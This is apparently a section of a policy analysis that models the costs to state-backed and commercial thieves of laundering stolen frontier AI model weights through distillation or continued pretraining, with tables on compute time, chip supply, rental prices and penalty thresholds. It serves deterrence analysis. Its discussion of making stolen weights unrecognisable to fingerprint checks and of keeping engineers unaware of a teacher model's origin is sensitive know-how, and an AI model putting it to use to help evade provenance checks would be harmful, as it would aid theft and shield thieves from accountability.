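Distilling the stolen model into a fresh network on 5 trillion tokens uses up about 5% of an eight-month lead for a thief with 50,000 accelerators, and about 48% for a thief with 5,000. A thief who never releases the model doesn't need to launder it and loses none of the lead. But whether to launder depends less on the size of the cluster than on how much laundering lowers the chance of identification.

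### The thieves and their chips

- **The laboratory** is state-backed, has 50,000 accelerators and wants to publish the stolen model's weights as its own work.
- **The firm** has 5,000 accelerators and wants to sell access to the model while keeping the weights private.
- **The secret user** has the laboratory's resources but lets only its own staff use the model.

Both cluster sizes have real counterparts. An accelerator in the reference case does about as much useful work as an Nvidia H100 running efficiently. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. The firm's nearest match is an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators that DeepSeek's founder reportedly described to investors in July 2026. Those 16,000 would do slightly less work than the firm's 5,000 accelerators, based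 on the training speeds that *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates for Huawei's newest chips. DeepSeek also appears to have Nvidia chips, which it keeps for its most important training runs.

An eight-month lead is worth $610 million to the laboratory, as before, and the secret user gets the same figure for lack of a better estimate. The firm's lead is assumed to be worth $61 million because it has a tenth of the chips for serving customers. At $10 per million tokens and a third of the theoretical speed, both assumptions, its accelerators would bring in about $580,000 a day, of which $240,000 would pay for the chips. The remaining $340,000 is somewhat less than the $500,000 a day that a $61 million lead would earn at the start, so $61 million may be too high. Selling access is also a small business in China so far. According to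 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the country's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### How much of the lead each route uses up

The table counts only the time the chips take, using the operation counts from the earlier sections.

| Route | Laboratory | Share of an 8-month lead | Firm | Share of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture conversion, 100 billion tokens | 0.2 days | 0.1% | 2.3 days | 1% |
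| Distillation into the thief's own model | 1.5 days | 0.6% | 15 days | 6% |
| Continued pretraining, 5.5 trillion tokens | 9.5 days | 4% | 95 days | 39% |
| Short distillation, 5 trillion tokens | 12 days | 5% | 116 days | 48% |
| Longer distillation, 15 trillion tokens | 35 days | 14% | 347 days | all |
| Full distillation, 50 trillion tokens | 116 days | 48% | 1,157 days | all |

The firm could avoid most of the delay by renting another 45,000 chips for 12 days, and its computing bill would still be $28 million. A small thief's costs therefore depend heavily on whether anyone will rent to it.

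These times leave out the work of restoring a laundered model's post-training and testing it, which we assume takes the laboratory two weeks and the firm four. About two of the firm's four weeks are computing time on its chips. The times also leave out any capability the model may lose, which has the same effect as a shorter lead. The next table adds both, counting lost capability as one to three months for short distillation and zero to one month for the other routes.

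| Thief and route | 4-month lead | 8-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, conversion | 12–37% | 6–18% | 4–12% |
| Laboratory, continued pretraining | 19–44% | 10–22% | 6–15% |
| Laboratory, short distillation | 46–96% | 23–48% | 15–32% |
| Laboratory, full distillation | all | 53–66% | 36–44% |
| Firm, conversion | 25–50% | 12–25% | 8–17% |
| Firm, continued pretraining | all | 51–63% | 34–42% |
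| Firm, short distillation | all | 72–97% | 48–64% |
| Firm, full distillation | all | all | all |

Short distillation loses the laboratory two to four months of its eight-month lead, mostly because the resulting model is less capable, so the earlier 5% figure seems to understate the loss. Conversion and ordinary continued pretraining set the laboratory back less but leave the stolen weights recognisable.

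Recent estimates don't settle which column applies. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a gap of up to nine months as chip controls tighten. If the gap is four months, short distillation could lose the laboratory nearly everything it stole.

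### The equation filled in

The next table applies the net-gain equation to short distillation, assuming an eight-month lead, one month of lost capability and a penalty of $100 million. The chances of identification are invented. The laboratory's are the earlier 90% before laundering and 20% after. The firm starts at 30% because it keeps the weights private, and laundering halves that. The secret user has a 10% chance of being identified by evidence outside the model.

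| $ million | Laboratory | Firm | Secret user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the lead (V) | 610 | 61 | 610 |
| Computing (K) | −31 | −31 | 0 |
| Delay (D) | −121 | −51 | 0 |
| Lost capability (Q) | −127 | −5 | 0 |
| Expected penalty (p × F) | −20 | −15 | −10 |
| **Net gain (G)** | **311** | **−41** | **600** |
| Net gain without laundering | 520 | 31 | 600 |

At this penalty, laundering isn't worth it for either the laboratory or the firm. The laboratory would spend $279 million to avoid $70 million of expected penalty. The firm would turn a small profit into a loss, because the $31 million computing bill alone is half of what its lead is worth. Lost capability costs the firm little only because most of the value has already been lost to the delay.

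### Reasons the cost may be lower

The best argument that laundering hardly matters is that the laboratory can keep using the original while it launders a copy for release. Its staff get the full benefit from the first day, so delay and lost capability reduce only the value of releasing the model. If internal use accounts for 40% of the lead's value, or $244 million, the cost of laundering falls from $279 million to about $180 million. Internal use also needs chips, but setting aside a tenth of the cluster for staff would lengthen distillation only from 12 days to 13.

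This argument is sound for a laboratory, and it gets stronger the more the thief values the model as a research tool. In the extreme case, the laboratory is in the same position as the secret user. The argument is weak for the firm, which stole the model to sell it.

Another argument is that the thief would have done some of the training anyway. If the laboratory was about to train a model of this size, it would already have planned for six of the eight operations that distillation takes per token. Only running the teacher is extra. The added computing cost then falls from $28 million to $7 million for short distillation, and from $278 million to $69 million for full distillation. But customers still have to wait for the whole run. A full distillation that starts on the day of the theft ends 116 days later, even if the laboratory had already planned to train a model, so the lead still shrinks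 by 48%. Accepting this argument therefore removes much of K but hardly any of D. The wait would be shorter for a laboratory with a suitable run already under way.

The laboratory can also use the stolen model for tasks such as writing code, preparing data and testing the student, which could shorten the part of the schedule that depends on people. If this halved the roughly 12 days of post-training not spent computing, the laboratory would save about $15 million. The model can't make the chips faster, although a very good one might find a more efficient way to train the student.

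### Chips

The opposite objection is that the reference case makes accelerators look too easy to get, at least for a Chinese thief. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round its controls by using American chips remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and covers data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

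Overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms, according to an estimate quoted by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*. Their other evidence suggests that firms can't easily replace it at home:

- Nvidia has stopped shipping its H200 chips to China, and Beijing has reportedly held up about 600,000 of them in Hong Kong.
- SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity.
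- Buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest domestic chips.

Smuggling has filled part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total.

A state-backed laboratory could probably still put together 50,000 accelerators. The firm is worse off because it relied on renting to avoid a 116-day run. Kok and colleagues quote an analyst who expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, since they would have to rent from their rivals.

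The type of chip matters as much as the number. The table applies Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimates for training runs to the laboratory's distillation, assuming 50,000 chips in each row. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The researchers think these were probably of the same class as Huawei's older Ascend 910B.

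| Chip | Short distillation | Share of an 8-month lead | Full distillation | Share of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 4 days | 2% | 42 days | 17% |
| Reference accelerator | 12 days | 5% | 116 days | 48% |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 41 days | 17% | 408 days | all |
| Meituan's domestic accelerators | 66 days | 27% | 660 days | all |

The Ascend 950DT row is very uncertain. Short distillation could take 28 to 122 days, depending on how often machines fail and how well engineers tune them.

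A laboratory with only domestic chips would probably also find a stolen American model harder to use. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham expect that a model trained on Huawei's chips would have to suit their memory, networking and software, and the stolen model was probably not built for them. This gives the thief a second reason to distil, because a new student model can have whatever design the chips handle best. Part of the laundering bill would therefore also go towards making the model easier to use.

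Scarcity also makes the theft more valuable. Tencent's president said on 18 November that the new rule would probably affect the training timelines of its next models (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and American AI companies simultaneously restricting the methods Chinese developers have relied on. A laboratory that can neither rent chips nor query American models falls further behind, so stolen weights would save it more months. If its cluster halved but the lead it gained from the theft grew from eight months to nine, short distillation would take 8% of that lead instead of 5%.

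### What accelerator time costs now

The reference price of $2 an hour is too low for late 2026. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). On 28 November, the newer B300 cost $10.85 an hour (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). If a B300 trains models as fast as the GB300 in the table above, it does nearly three times the work of a reference accelerator, so its price is equivalent to about $3.90 per reference accelerator-hour.

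At $2.74 to $3.90 an hour, computing for short distillation costs $38 million to $54 million instead of $28 million, and computing for full distillation costs $381 million to $542 million. The higher prices hurt the firm more than the laboratory, because $54 million is almost the whole value of the firm's lead. For the laboratory, delay and lost capability still cost much more than computing.

A laboratory that owns its chips can't use them for other work while they are laundering the stolen model, so 12 days of laundering may delay its next model by 12 days. If each of those days costs as much as the first day's delay to the stolen model, the loss is $58 million, about twice the computing bill at $2 an hour. This figure replaces K rather than adding to it.

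How long the next model is delayed depends on how busy the cluster already is. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the final training run may be a fifth or less of all the computing a new model needs, including experiments and post-training. On that estimate, developing the reference model would occupy the laboratory's cluster for at least 434 days. Short distillation would take less than 3% of that time and full distillation about 27%. The laboratory could probably make room for the short run by dropping some experiments, but not for the full one.

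### Staff and secrecy

Skilled engineers are scarce as well, though their salaries are a minor cost. A hundred engineers, at an assumed $1 million a year each, cost about $8 million for a month. If their absence delayed the next model by a week, the delay would cost $35 million, again assuming $5 million a day. Laboratories that use domestic chips may have fewer engineers to spare. Meituan had to divide its training work across the cluster in six ways to make up for weaker hardware, and invented another method for one unusual part of the model.

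A bigger team is also more likely to leak. Suppose that each person who knows about the theft has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With n people, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 2% for 20 people and 18% for 200. If the penalty is $1 billion, those extra 16 percentage points cost the thief $160 million, nearly as much as the rest of the laboratory's laundering. However, most of the engineers needn't know. Someone who distils a model can do the job believing that the teacher is an internal prototype.

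Chinese laboratories have had trouble keeping other secrets. After DeepSeek's founder answered investors' questions in private for about four hours, a transcript circulated so widely that the company reportedly paused its fundraising. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) recounts two allegations about chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips, and a White House adviser said in 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to advanced chips in Thailand. Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of the smuggling and called the claim far-fetched. Even if both allegations are true, they are a biased sample, because it leaves out any secrets that were kept.

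The secret user faces this risk too. If thousands of researchers use the model, any of them might wonder where it came from.

### The input that matters most

If the laboratory gets 40% of the lead's value from internal use, laundering by short distillation costs it about $180 million and lowers the chance of identification by 70 percentage points. Laundering is then better than releasing the model unchanged if the penalty for being identified exceeds about $260 million ($180 million divided by 0.7). The table shows how this threshold changes when one input is varied at a time.

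| Input | Base value | Range | Penalty at which laundering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per accelerator-hour | $2 | $2 to $4 | $260 million to $300 million |
| Accelerators | 50,000 | 100,000 to 5,000 | $240 million to $530 million |
| Post-training and testing | 2 weeks | 1 week to 60 days | $230 million to $390 million |
| Lost capability | 1 month | none to 3 months | $150 million to $430 million |
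| Value of the lead | $610 million | $305 million to $1.22 billion | $150 million to $470 million |
| Share of value from internal use | 40% | 80% to none | $120 million to $400 million |
| Cut in the chance of identification | 70 points | 80 to 10 points | $230 million to $1.8 billion |

The estimate depends most on how much laundering reduces the chance of identification, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it. The price of accelerator time affects the estimate least and is the easiest input to look up, so an analyst needs to spend little time on it.

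The last row understates the problem for the thief. If laundering lowers the chance of identification by only 10 points, the laboratory would do better to cancel the release and keep the model for its own staff once the penalty reaches about $460 million, well short of $1.8 billion. On these figures, laundering can be the best choice only if it cuts the chance of identification from 90% to about 50% or lower. Ordinary continued pretraining seems unlikely to manage that against an examiner who has both sets of weights.

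### Launder, keep it private or don't steal

With a penalty of F, in millions of dollars, the laboratory's options are worth:

- releasing the model unchanged: 610 − 0.9 × F
- laundering a copy for release and using the original internally: 430 − 0.2 × F
- using the model only internally: 244 − 0.1 × F
- not stealing: 0

| Penalty | Best choice for the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Below $260 million | Release the model unchanged |
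| $260 million to $1.9 billion | Launder a copy and release it |
| $1.9 billion to $2.4 billion | Keep the model private |
| Above $2.4 billion | Don't steal it |

The laboratory launders over a wide range because releasing the model is worth a lot to it and the example assumes that laundering works well. If laundering left a 40% chance of identification instead of 20%, the range would run from about $360 million to $620 million, and above that the laboratory would keep the model private.

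The firm has reason to launder only within a narrow range of penalties. Short distillation would cost it more than its lead is worth, so its only realistic option is to distil the stolen model into one of its own. With one month of lost capability, this costs about $29 million and lowers the chance of identification from 30% to 15%. If the penalty is below about $195 million, the firm does better to sell access to the stolen model as it is. Above that, laundering is worthwhile until the penalty reaches $211 million, when the firm would do better not to steal.

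The secret user steals unless the penalty exceeds $6.1 billion, ten times the value of the lead. Fingerprint checks don't affect that figure, but better security by the owner or a higher chance of exposure by other means would change it.

These thresholds matter only if actual penalties come close to them. No one is known to have been penalized for releasing a model built from stolen frontier weights. The closest evidence concerns companies accused of other things, and neither the accusations nor blacklisting has driven them out of the market. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, describes Chinese open-weight models as already widely used across the American economy, despite distillation accusations against several of their developers. One of those developers, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), is on the US Entity List, which restricts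 its access to American technology, but in September it still released a model that an American developer rated comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks.

The committees recommend imposing costs on illicit extraction. For deterrence, it matters whether those costs fall specifically on the thief. The November rule on remote computing applies to companies based in China whether or not they have stolen anything. A thief therefore bears the same costs under the rule as an honest competitor, so the rule adds nothing to F.

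Investors might impose a larger penalty than governments have. In July 2026 Moonshot raised money at a valuation of $35 billion, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. If proof of theft cut the value of such a company by 1%, its owners would lose $350 million, enough to make laundering worthwhile for the laboratory in this example. A 7% fall would be enough to make the theft itself not worthwhile.
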